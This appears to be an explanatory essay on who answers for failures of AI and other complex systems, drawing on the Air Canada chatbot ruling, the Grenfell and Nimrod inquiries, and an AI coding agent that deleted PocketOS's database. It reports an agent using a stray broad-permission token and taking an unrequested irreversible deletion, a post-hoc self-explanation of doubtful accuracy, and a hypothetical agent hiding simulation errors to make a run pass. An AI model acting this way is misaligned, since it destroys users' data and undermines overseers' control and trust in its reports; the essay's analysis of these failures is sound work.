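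According to Business Law Today, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. It also argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" in its February 2024 decision. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports that the tribunal found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal considered it unreasonable to expect visitors to check one part of a website against another, and it ordered Air Canada to pay a total of C$812.02.

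The tribunal thus refused to make checking the passenger's job. Its reasoning would be less useful to the buyer's firm in the contract case, which had accepted terms requiring it to check the output. The tribunal held the airline responsible but did not determine whether its web team, its fares department or someone else should have tested the chatbot's answers.

After an automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the Dutch tax authority similarly argued, according to Reed and colleagues, that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

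California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or point to the fault of others, so a vendor and a deployer can still blame each other. A court has to decide which people or companies are responsible, and it does so only after somebody sues.

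### Laws that depend on someone else's judgment

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit before they use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. They must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence.

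In practice, the employer first decides whether the law covers its tool. Two companies can buy the same software, and only the one that gives the score more weight than any other factor needs an audit. If the other decides that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, it publishes nothing. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, has judged itself exempt or does not use such a tool. The required audit examines only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that unfairly rejects older applicants could pass it.

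The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants may not know that an employer used a tool. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The audit doesn't establish how many companies broke the law, but it suggests that a regulator's finding of one violation is poor evidence that the other companies were properly checked.

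The EU's AI Act also lets a provider judge that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. Unlike the New York employer, the provider must document its reasons, and a regulator can demand to see them and disagree with them.

The limits of a regulator's powers can also leave a gap. Reed and colleagues describe how Ofcom, the British communications regulator, investigated illegal AI-generated images on the platform X. Ofcom could examine how X had handled the risk that users would encounter the images, but not how the standalone version of the chatbot Grok created them.

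### How supply chains break up accountability

Reed and colleagues argue that these difficulties have a common cause. Regulators usually place duties on the company that carries out an activity, such as a bank that lends money, assuming it knows and can control the risks. When the bank uses an AI agent, the model's developer and the firms that adapted it hold part of that knowledge and control.

In theory the bank could demand the missing information by contract, but its suppliers may treat that information as confidential, and the bank may not know what to ask for. A failure for which the bank is legally responsible may therefore start with one supplier, or result from several suppliers' choices that were each reasonable on their own. Reed and colleagues conclude that the law leaves users of AI liable for risks they can neither understand nor control. They would keep the user primarily responsible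 but also hold each supplier to account according to its contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent harm.

The law is already clear about who answers for a failure, since neither Air Canada nor the Dutch tax authority escaped responsibility. That does not give the bank the developer's test results, and without them the bank's own checks may concentrate on the wrong errors. The new duty to disclose failure modes under Article 25 moves in the direction that Reed and colleagues favour, but it applies only to high-risk systems, only when someone else becomes the provider, and only if the vendor has not ruled out such a change.

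### Whether liability is enough

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory agrees that liability can make organisations more careful, but argues that "who pays after failure" is a different question from what stops a doubtful action from going through. He is answering a reply many people would make, that no special rules are needed because a company that has to pay for errors will find its own way to prevent them. He accepts that we hold the people and organisations that design and use autopilots and medical devices to account, rather than the devices themselves.

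His example is an agent tasked with rescuing a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic, which would hide the error the scientists needed to see. The laboratory might later be liable for the result, but that does not stop the agent from making the change. Somebody has to turn that liability into a control beforehand, for instance by requiring an independent reviewer to approve such changes.

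The financial motive may also be weak. Suppose an airline's chatbot misleads 1,000 passengers a year, costing them C$650 each, and ten of them win awards the size of Moffatt's. The passengers lose C$650,000 and the airline pays about C$8,100, far less than the salary of someone to check the chatbot's answers. Group claims, larger awards or damage to the airline's reputation would change that calculation.

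Liability can discourage detection. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that does little monitoring can plausibly say it did not know of a fault, whereas one that monitors thoroughly produces evidence against itself. If a bank's checks reveal bias in its lending, that finding may expose it to action under financial regulation, data protection law and the AI Act, so a lawyer who thinks only about liability might advise the bank not to check.

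Some laws assign preventive duties more directly, as workplace safety law does to employers and British financial regulation does to senior bank managers. In Moffatt's case, liability came too late to prevent the harm. Air Canada said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but it learned of the error from Moffatt, who had already paid the higher fare.

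## What accident inquiries found when everyone relied on someone else

After a disaster that kills many people, investigators ask who should have caught the danger, whereas the tribunal that ruled against Air Canada didn't need to ask which department should have caught the chatbot's error. Investigators read years of correspondence and ask staff what they thought their colleagues were checking. Two British inquiries did this in unusual detail, one into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire and the other into the 2006 loss of the military aircraft Nimrod XV230. Neither accident involved AI, but in both, several organisations could have caught the danger, and each was reassured by the others' involvement.

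Many investigators would describe these accidents with the Swiss cheese model, which explains a good deal but can mislead someone looking for a failure that no layer of oversight owns.

### Slices and holes

The British psychologist James Reason came to the study of accidents through everyday slips. In the early 1970s, he was making tea when his cat began howling for food, and he put a spoonful of cat food in the teapot. Larouzee and Le Coze, in *Good and bad reasons* (2020), describe how his interest moved during the 1980s from such slips to whole organisations. Reports on disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger had shown that an operator's mistake explained little by itself.

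Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot who misreads a dial. A latent condition is a weakness, such as poor training or inadequate maintenance, that results from earlier decisions, often made far from the scene. Reason compared latent conditions, which can lie dormant for years, to germs that cause no illness until other factors join them. He thought people high in an organisation could create more latent conditions than people lower down.

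The drawing dates from 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched a row of overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added holes. Each plane stood for part of the organisation or one of its defences. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, later suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese, which Reason used in a medical journal in 2000. The slices are defences and the holes are their weaknesses. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice.

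In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins explains the appeal of several layers of defence. If the layers are independent and each rarely fails, they will almost never all fail together. For example, four independent checks that each miss one error in ten would together miss only one in ten thousand. Hopkins adds that major accidents usually happen because defences that people thought were in place were not, rather than because independent defences all happened to fail at once.

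The firm in the contract case had four layers, but none searched for missing clauses, so the one-in-ten-thousand calculation does not apply. The uptime tests and the privacy review may have been excellent. In the drawing, they would be slices with no holes, placed outside the error's path. An unowned failure is one that no slice was meant to catch, so it differs from a hole, which is a weakness in a defence against a particular hazard.

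Reason allowed for missing defences, which an investigator can draw as a slice that is all hole. But the investigator has to think of the missing check first, and a picture of existing slices encourages people to inspect those. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 questionnaire in which Perneger showed the drawing to health professionals familiar with the model. Most recognised that mending a hole would make the system safer, but few chose the answer "add a barrier".

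### The dispute over the model

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects the model as a reinvention of the domino theory that H.W. Heinrich published in 1931. Heinrich pictured an injury as the last of five dominoes. The first four were, in order, a person's "social environment and ancestry", a personal fault, an unsafe act or physical hazard, and the accident. According to Leveson, Reason's version also assumes that each failure leads to the next. She thinks it encourages a search for a single root cause, puts too much emphasis on human error, and leaves out systemic factors and decisions made years earlier.

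Hopkins replies that none of these charges is true. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is enough to bring down the last. In Reason's model, the failure of one defence does not topple the next, which will normally stop the accident. Each failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient on its own. Latent conditions are systemic and can be years old. A fuller 1997 version of the drawing includes a path to an accident without any unsafe act at the front line. Hopkins cites the two space shuttle losses, in which the crews did nothing wrong.

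Sidney Dekker's objection is more philosophical. In *Safety Differently* (2015), he argues that the model belongs to a tradition, going back to Descartes and Newton, that doesn't suit organisations. That tradition expects large effects to have equally large causes, he says, but disasters can grow out of small, ordinary decisions by people doing normal work. He also doubts the value of looking back for causes, since nobody could have known enough to predict the outcome. Hopkins answers that Newton's laws don't imply this about accidents, since a light pull on a trigger can kill someone. He argues that investigators need only find conditions that someone could have changed to prevent the accident, even if those conditions wouldn't have let anyone predict it. He accepts that hindsight distorts judgments of blame, but considers it useful for prevention.

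Other critics find the model too general, because it gives no method for relating its slices and holes to real defences. Reason conceded that no experiment could refute it and said he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense. In 1997, he had also worried that investigators were going too far in searching for causes remote from the accident.

Hopkins is right about the dominoes, but Larouzee and Le Coze report another point of Dekker's that matters for AI oversight. People who picture a system as a set of separate parts may check the quality of each part and never examine how the parts work together, as happened with the ward alarm in Schnurr's imaginary hospital.

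Any accident has endless necessary causes, including the victim having gone to work that day, so Hopkins recommends concentrating on those that someone can control. He doesn't settle who that someone is when no one owns the failure.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson's alternative, set out in *Safety III* (2020), treats safety as a property of the whole system that emerges from how its parts interact. An accident can therefore happen even when no part has broken, if nothing keeps the interactions within safe limits. She calls the system of controls that should do this a safety control structure. Its controllers may be machines or people, from a thermostat to a regulator. Each acts on the level below, receives feedback from it, and relies on a "process model", its estimate of the state of what it controls.

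After an accident, an investigator who uses this approach asks the same questions about each controller. What was it responsible for, and what did it do or fail to do? What did it believe, and why did that seem reasonable at the time? In the contract case, with some details added, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Project team | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| What was it responsible for? | Keeping the assistant available | Meeting contract deadlines |
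| What could it have done about a missing clause? | Compared sample summaries with contracts | Reread the whole contract |
| What feedback did it get? | Uptime figures and fault reports | The summary alone |
| What did it believe? | Buyers were checking the summaries | The working group had checked accuracy |
| Why did that seem reasonable? | The firm's policy told staff to check output | The assistant was on the approved list |

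The answers show both the gap and the beliefs that kept people from noticing it. The row on feedback also explains why nobody found the mistake sooner, because uptime figures don't measure whether a clause is missing and a summary can read fluently without it.

Leveson expects problems at the boundaries between controllers and wherever two of them share a task. Her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* repeats an example from a steelworks, where a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stopped working. It stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it.

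Hopkins finds nothing wrong with Leveson's approach and considers it very similar to Reason's. The two may well be close as explanations of accidents, but someone using Reason's approach looks for holes in the existing defences, while someone using Leveson's starts with a danger and asks who was controlling it. Leveson's approach is better suited to finding unowned failures, although it still depends on somebody having thought of the danger.

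### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a high-rise block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread rapidly up the outside of the building, mainly because a refurbishment finished the year before had covered the walls with aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a combustible plastic. The insulation boards behind the panels did not comply with the guidance on combustible materials in tall buildings.

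The client was the tenant management organisation (TMO) that ran Grenfell Tower for the local council. Studio E was the architect, Rydon the principal contractor, Harley the cladding subcontractor and Exova the fire engineer. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), Studio E, Rydon and Harley were all casual about their contracts, and either did not properly understand their obligations or paid little attention to them. Each assumed that fire safety was another firm's concern, and everyone who helped choose the materials for the outer wall believed that someone else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe.

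The Inquiry did not accept that belief as an excuse. CIBSE Journal's *A disaster waiting to happen* reports that the Inquiry held Studio E responsible for the wall's design and the choice of materials. It also found that a reasonably competent architect would have recognised the danger of the panels and warned the TMO. Rydon was in charge of the whole project but did not make sure that its subcontractors and consultants understood who was responsible for what. Harley appears to have relied on others to make the design safe. Neither Rydon nor Harley knew enough about the official fire safety guidance to judge whether anyone had followed it.

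The fire engineer, Exova, was the obvious firm to rely on. It wrote a fire safety strategy for the existing building and began another for the refurbished one. In an outline version from November 2013, Exova stated that the changes would not make external fire spread worse, but that a later version would confirm this with an analysis. It never produced that version. When Rydon took over the project, it did not engage Exova, and neither the TMO nor the design team made sure that Exova finished the strategy. The Inquiry describes the result as a significant gap in the advice that the TMO and the designers should have had.

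In a passage quoted by Building, the Inquiry found that Exova's involvement still gave the client and the design team "a false sense of security" and led some to believe that fire safety had received proper attention. Exova had not done the analysis the others were relying on. To complete its work, it would have had to find out what the panels and the insulation were made of, and notice that cavity barriers, which stop fire travelling through gaps inside a wall, were missing in key places.

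The council's building control department made the last check before work began. It normally had five weeks to decide whether the plans complied with the Building Regulations. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that this check should have caught any errors in the design or the materials, but building control did not examine either properly. The law also required the council to consult the fire authority. An expert's evidence to the Inquiry suggests that this would have helped little, because the council and the fire authority both expected the consultation to deal only with escape routes and firefighters' access, except on the most complex or dangerous projects. Fire spread over the outside walls came under a separate legal requirement, so an outsider who learned that the fire authority had seen the plans could easily have overestimated what it had checked.

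Many of those involved could not have explained how the wall was supposed to comply. Under the official guidance, designers of a tall building could either use insulation and filler materials of limited combustibility, with suitable outer surfaces, or rely on data from a full-scale fire test. Most witnesses who gave evidence about the design thought the project had taken the first route or did not know which one it had taken.

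Grenfell is only partly an example of an unowned failure, because the architect and building control both had duties that covered the wall. But no firm recognised the duty as its own and carried it out. Dividing the work better would not have solved every problem, since a clear contract is little protection against a manufacturer that misleads its customers. In its statement on publication, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry said that the parties were not equally to blame and that most had contributed through incompetence, but some through "dishonesty and greed". Parliament has since changed the law on who answers for the safety of such buildings.

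### RAF Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the crew of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, had just refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan when two warnings alerted them to a fire. The aircraft exploded about six minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and met a very hot pipe in a bay low in the fuselage. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no automatic fire-extinguishing system. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

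The design flaws had been in the Nimrod for decades, and the best opportunity to find them was the aircraft's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The Nimrod's took nearly four years to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

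Those involved correspond quite closely to the layers around a purchased AI system. BAE Systems, whose predecessors had built and modified the aircraft, was the vendor and carried out the first two phases of the work. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team looked after the aircraft and carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The users were the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's home base. They had no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few even knew it existed, according to the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

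BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both groups. Many entries had only a vague recommendation that somebody should do further work. At the 2004 handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open.

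The project team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully, but it signed off the work without doing so. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, then signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". The second and third organisations had largely taken the first one's word, although anyone who saw all three names on the safety case would have assumed that each had examined it.

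Most of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems later apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, in a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

H73 was almost an unowned failure at first, because a recommendation for "further work" does not assign the work to anyone. The project team later became its owner by assessing the hazard and accepting it, but it owned the hazard only in name, for reasons that go well beyond one careless signature. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes a defence logistics organisation that had to cut costs by 20% in five years while supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. The project team had a relatively junior person manage the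 safety case. The team's leader, whose job a witness called "awesome", told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness.

In 1998 a team set up by the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety warned the ministry that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the Nimrod's safety. Its concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment" in the notes of a meeting that September. In the following years the ministry dismantled several safeguards, including the inspectorate. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the project team's failures but did not excuse them.

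### Diluted responsibility and management by committee

Haddon-Cave drew wider conclusions in a 2013 speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. He began with the complexity of the ministry's organisation, rules and safety processes. The immediate effect of this complexity was to dilute responsibility, until "it was difficult to divine who was responsible or accountable for what". Each new body or procedure may have been sensible, but it also gave everyone else another reason to think that somebody was dealing with a problem.

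Haddon-Cave also criticised management by committee and consensus. He said the ministry had a great many committees and working parties on safety, and he worried that people take comfort from agreement. A committee of ten can approve a document that no member has read closely, because each assumes that someone else has, and the minutes will still record a unanimous decision. He preferred to have someone awkward in the room who would ask for proof. The ministry rewarded conformity and had moved decisions away from the people with the most direct working knowledge.

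A working group that approves AI systems is open to the same criticism, particularly if it sees only what applicants submit. Haddon-Cave called the general problem "paper safety" and found that audits of safety cases did little to correct it. The audits examined whether an organisation had followed the process, but seldom whether the safety case was any good. Witnesses had said much the same to an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One, a former railway inspector, said auditors tended to chase paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

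He also warned organisations not to outsource their thinking. A customer that buys expert work must know enough to question the result, which he called being an "intelligent customer". The project team had a contractor to write the safety case and an adviser to review it, so it felt little need to read the safety case itself. A firm could treat an AI vendor's test report the same way, filing it as proof of testing without checking whether the tests covered long contracts.

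These are one investigator's judgments after a two-year inquiry, and he did not compare the ministry with organisations whose committees worked well. But he found twelve parallels with the organisational causes of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, including outsourcing to contractors and diluted risk management, so the problems were not unique to the RAF.

### Signs that were visible beforehand

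Grenfell and the Nimrod case shared some warning signs, which people could have seen before anyone died. The last column lists places where a reviewer might find their equivalents around an AI system.

| Sign | Grenfell Tower | Nimrod XV230 | Possible equivalent with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfinished document that others rely on | The strategy promised an analysis of external fire spread that never came | 40% of hazards were still "Open" | A system in daily use whose risk assessment still has entries marked "to follow" |
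| Unclear roles | Studio E, Rydon and Harley were casual about their contracts | QinetiQ never clarified its role | A contract or committee remit that mentions "quality" but names no check |
| Approval without proper examination | Building control did not properly examine the materials | QinetiQ signed without reading the reports | An approver who cannot describe any of the system's known errors |
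| An absent adviser | Rydon did not engage Exova after taking over | The project team did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the work | A consultant who tested the prototype and left before the launch |

An adviser's departure midway is especially easy to overlook, because the early reports stay in the file under the adviser's name. A reviewer should therefore compare the date and version of the last thing the adviser examined with what is in use now. For unfinished documents, it helps to list every open entry and ask who has agreed to close it and by when. If BAE Systems' customer had made such a list in 2004, it could hardly have missed that 40% of the hazards were open.

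Asking approvers what they read is more awkward, particularly if they are senior, but one or two specific questions are usually enough. Someone who has read a test report can say what the system got wrong. If nobody in the working group can, the group's approval should not count as a check on accuracy, even if the minutes record it as one.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Inquiries are held only after disasters, so we don't know how many building projects had an unfinished fire strategy and a casual contract but came to no harm. The signs in the table may be common everywhere. They are good reasons to look more closely at an oversight arrangement, but we can't tell from them how likely it is to fail.

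The dangers were also better understood than many AI failures are. Fire safety guidance already dealt with combustible materials on tall buildings, and the Nimrod's records listed H73. A competent person who read the right document could have raised the alarm. In the contract case, someone could have read every document in the file without learning that the assistant leaves out renewal clauses, because nobody had tested for it. There is also no generally accepted limit on how many clauses a summary may omit, so people might disagree about whether a test result was acceptable.

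In other ways AI is easier to check. A firm can run its assistant on 200 old contracts in an afternoon, compare the results, and switch the assistant off if they are bad, whereas replacing the cladding on a tower is slow and expensive. Many AI errors are also small and frequent, so evidence about them can build up before a serious loss occurs, provided that someone collects it. But a vendor can change the model overnight, and the test results may then no longer hold. One careful inspection of the cladding would have been useful for years, because cladding stays as the builders left it.

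The Grenfell refurbishment lasted from 2012 to 2016, and the Nimrod flew for more than a year after the safety case was finished. At any point in those periods, somebody could have asked who was checking the wall or the duct. When an AI agent has permission to delete data, a mistake may cause damage within seconds, so who is checking has to be settled before the agent starts work.

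## The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was part of Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it sent Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, one command that deleted both the database and its backups.

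Four companies had some control over what happened, and much of what they had promised or warned about is public, so the case is a good model for tracing other failures. An investigator first lists the events, with the evidence for each and who could have interrupted it, and then works out what each company controlled, what it had said it covered, and what it assumed the others were doing. This should show which types of failure nobody had accepted responsibility for.

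### From a credential mismatch to an empty database

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X on 25 April. Crane writes that the deletion happened on a Friday, the day after 23 April. The AI Incident Database also lists 24 April, though some reports give 25 April.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. When some login details did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway "volume", a unit of storage. This required an API token, a string of characters that lets software give commands to a service on an account holder's behalf. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The volume held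 the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Within ten minutes Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

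The 30 hours in the headlines are the time between the deletion and Crane's post. The missing data was restored on Sunday evening, about two days after the deletion. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making contact. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained, but Crane and Railway said the data had been recovered. The Deep Dive may have been describing the situation on Saturday.

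Two other accounts help to check Crane's. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the command, the token on the user's machine and the immediate deletion in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In an interview for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, Crane showed the interviewer the agent's rules, the file with the token and the session log on screen. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in the lesson.

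| Event | Evidence | Who could have interrupted it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent meets a mismatch in staging and turns to deletion | Crane's account; he showed ServiceNow the log | Anthropic, by training a more cautious model; PocketOS, by watching the session |
| Agent finds a token in an unrelated file | Crane; Railway confirms that the token was on the machine | PocketOS, by keeping it elsewhere; Cursor, by restricting what the agent reads |
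| Token allows deletion | Crane and Railway agree | Railway, by offering narrower tokens; PocketOS, by choosing one |
| Agent sends the command | Crane and Railway agree | Cursor, by asking a person first; PocketOS, by leaving that prompt on |
| Railway deletes the volume at once | Crane and Railway agree | Railway |
| Backups disappear too | Crane; Railway says they only looked unavailable | Railway, by storing them apart; PocketOS, by keeping its own copy |

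Crane is the source for the nine seconds, the token's original purpose and the age of the backup. These details are plausible, and he had the records, but nobody else has published proof of them.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. Its answer listed the rules it had broken and attributed the deletion to a guess that this would affect only staging. Crane presented the answer as the agent "on the record, in writing", and many news reports quoted it.

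The agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and asking it why it did something can produce a plausible story whether or not that story matches what happened. ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane whether the answer came from the original session or from a new one interpreting events afterwards. An answer from a new session would be even weaker evidence. The session log is better evidence because it records the commands in order.

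The confession can still help identify what to check. It quotes a rule that forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume through Railway is not a git command. Read literally, the quoted rule did not cover the deletion, although the agent wrote as if it had broken the rule. ServiceNow describes the rules on Crane's screen more broadly, as banning destructive commands the user had not requested. Anyone tracing the case should therefore read the rules file itself.

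### What PocketOS relied on

PocketOS chose the agent's task, wrote its project rules, decided where to keep the token, and could have kept a recent copy of its data with another company. In a firm this size, the user, the project team and the working group may be the same few people, so there may have been no one else to question these decisions.

Crane assumed the token worked only for the task he had created it for. He writes that he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete live data, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. "I thought we were protected," he told Leib. He had also expected Railway's backups to survive a deletion and Cursor's safeguards to stop one.

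Afterwards Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the way Railway stored backups, and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for later. He also contacted lawyers.

### What Cursor and Anthropic had offered

Cursor decides which tools its agent has and when the agent must stop for a person's approval. According to its documentation as of October 2025, Cursor required approval for every terminal command by default, but users who accepted the risk could switch this off. Cursor also offered a list of pre-approved commands, which it did not consider a security control. According to Crane, Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop actions that might destroy a production environment. A customer who read only the advertisement would have expected much more protection than one who read the documentation.

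The agent deleted the volume with a terminal command, so under Cursor's default setting a person should have had to approve it first. Crane's post does not mention whether approval was switched on, which is the most important missing fact for dividing the blame between PocketOS and Cursor. Either PocketOS had switched approval off, somebody approved the command, or Cursor's control failed. American Legal Blogger (2026) says the agent's configuration did not enforce manual approval, and suspects over-reliance or hubris in whoever set Cursor up.

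Requiring approval might not have prevented the deletion, though. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, without the word "production". A developer who thought the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it.

Cursor's other protections also had gaps. A reply in *Critical incident*, a Cursor forum thread about a different deletion, explains that the protection for files outside a project limits editing tools but not terminal commands.

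Anthropic trained the model, and training affects how readily an agent takes a drastic step without asking. But Anthropic did not create the token or design Railway's deletion command. Its consumer terms make users responsible for an agent's actions, though PocketOS used the model through Cursor, so other terms may have applied. By Crane's account, the model took an irreversible step that nobody had requested, so ServiceNow's claim that the model "didn't fail" is too generous. However, there is no sign that Anthropic had promised to prevent such steps.

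The Deep Dive reported that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement. What either company assumed about the others is therefore unknown, and anyone tracing the failure should record it that way rather than guess.

### What Railway had disclosed

Railway controlled what a token could do, how quickly a deletion took effect and where the backups were. It had disclosed all three weaknesses, but on separate pages. *Use the Public API* said that a personal token "will have access to all your resources". *Manage Volumes with the Public API* said that deleting a volume would permanently delete all its data. A list of caveats near the end of *Backups* included the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Someone who had read all three pages could have predicted the loss.

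Other information suggested the opposite. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing an account, had 48 hours to undo it. Abdelwahab had also described on Railway's blog a deletion process with a delay by default. Deletions through the API, the route that software uses, had no such delay.

Railway's staff knew that deletion worked differently through the API and the dashboard. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. An employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. The thread is marked "Solved", but the API still worked the same way when PocketOS's agent called it.

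In his first reply to Crane, Cooper added, "We have evals for this", meaning tests of how an AI system behaves. He may have been thinking of Railway's own agent, which holds destructive changes for a person to review and which Abdelwahab describes as continuously tested. Those tests would not cover another company's agent that found a token and called the API directly.

Railway had assumed that whoever called the API knew what they were asking for. Abdelwahab wrote that scripts had long relied on the API to carry out any authenticated request, and admitted that agents are stretching the assumptions behind the API. Cooper put more of the blame on the customer, citing a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token.

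### The failures nobody had accepted

One was a token that could do far more than its job required. Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both are partly right. Railway's *Public API* now says that account, workspace and project tokens differ in how much of a customer's system they reach, but it lists no limits on which operations they allow. A project token for staging would have kept the agent out of the live system, but one created to manage the live system's domains could apparently still have deleted its data.

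Customers had already noticed this. A forum user called mariocodesforfun had asked about read-only access and was told that tokens inherit the user's own permissions. Railway left it to customers to pick a suitable token, while Crane thought Railway had limited the token to the task, so each assumed the other was responsible for restricting access.

Nobody had taken responsibility for confirming irreversible actions requested by software, either. Railway asked people for confirmation in its dashboard, but its API ran any authenticated request. Cursor offered a confirmation prompt that customers could turn off. PocketOS had a written rule, which the model could read and still not follow. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the account holder.

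The storage of backups with the data they protect is less clear-cut. Railway had disclosed it, which left customers to keep another copy, and PocketOS's was three months old. Offsite "disaster backups", which Railway had not offered as a service, saved the data. Abdelwahab says the company keeps them whether or not a customer sets up any backups. Yet in *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, from about March 2026, an employee had told another customer that "we do not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes". The employee may have been mistaken, or may have meant only copies that customers can request. Either way, PocketOS could not have planned on a backup whose existence Railway's support staff denied.

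### A careless customer or a gap between vendors

Many people who read Crane's post blamed Crane. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"; Baba Aissa, 2026) describes the dispute and quotes one verdict in its title. There is a good case for that verdict, because PocketOS left a powerful token in an ordinary file, gave an agent access to that file and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Each of these mistakes would have been easy to avoid. A weekly copy with another provider would have limited the loss to a week of bookings, whatever the agent did.

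ServiceNow argues that there was a gap because each tool relied on something else to catch mistakes. Another customer's loss of a volume on 13 April is better evidence, because it shows that people other than Crane could unexpectedly lose data through the API. Railway fixed the API within a week, so the change cannot have been very difficult.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which scores AI losses for insurance, faults both the agent's access to a token with broad permissions and the design of Railway, the hosting company, which exposed the live data and its backups to the same deletion. The control score would rise only if the agent could not reach production credentials, deletion commands or backups without independent approval, and Railway stored backups separately.

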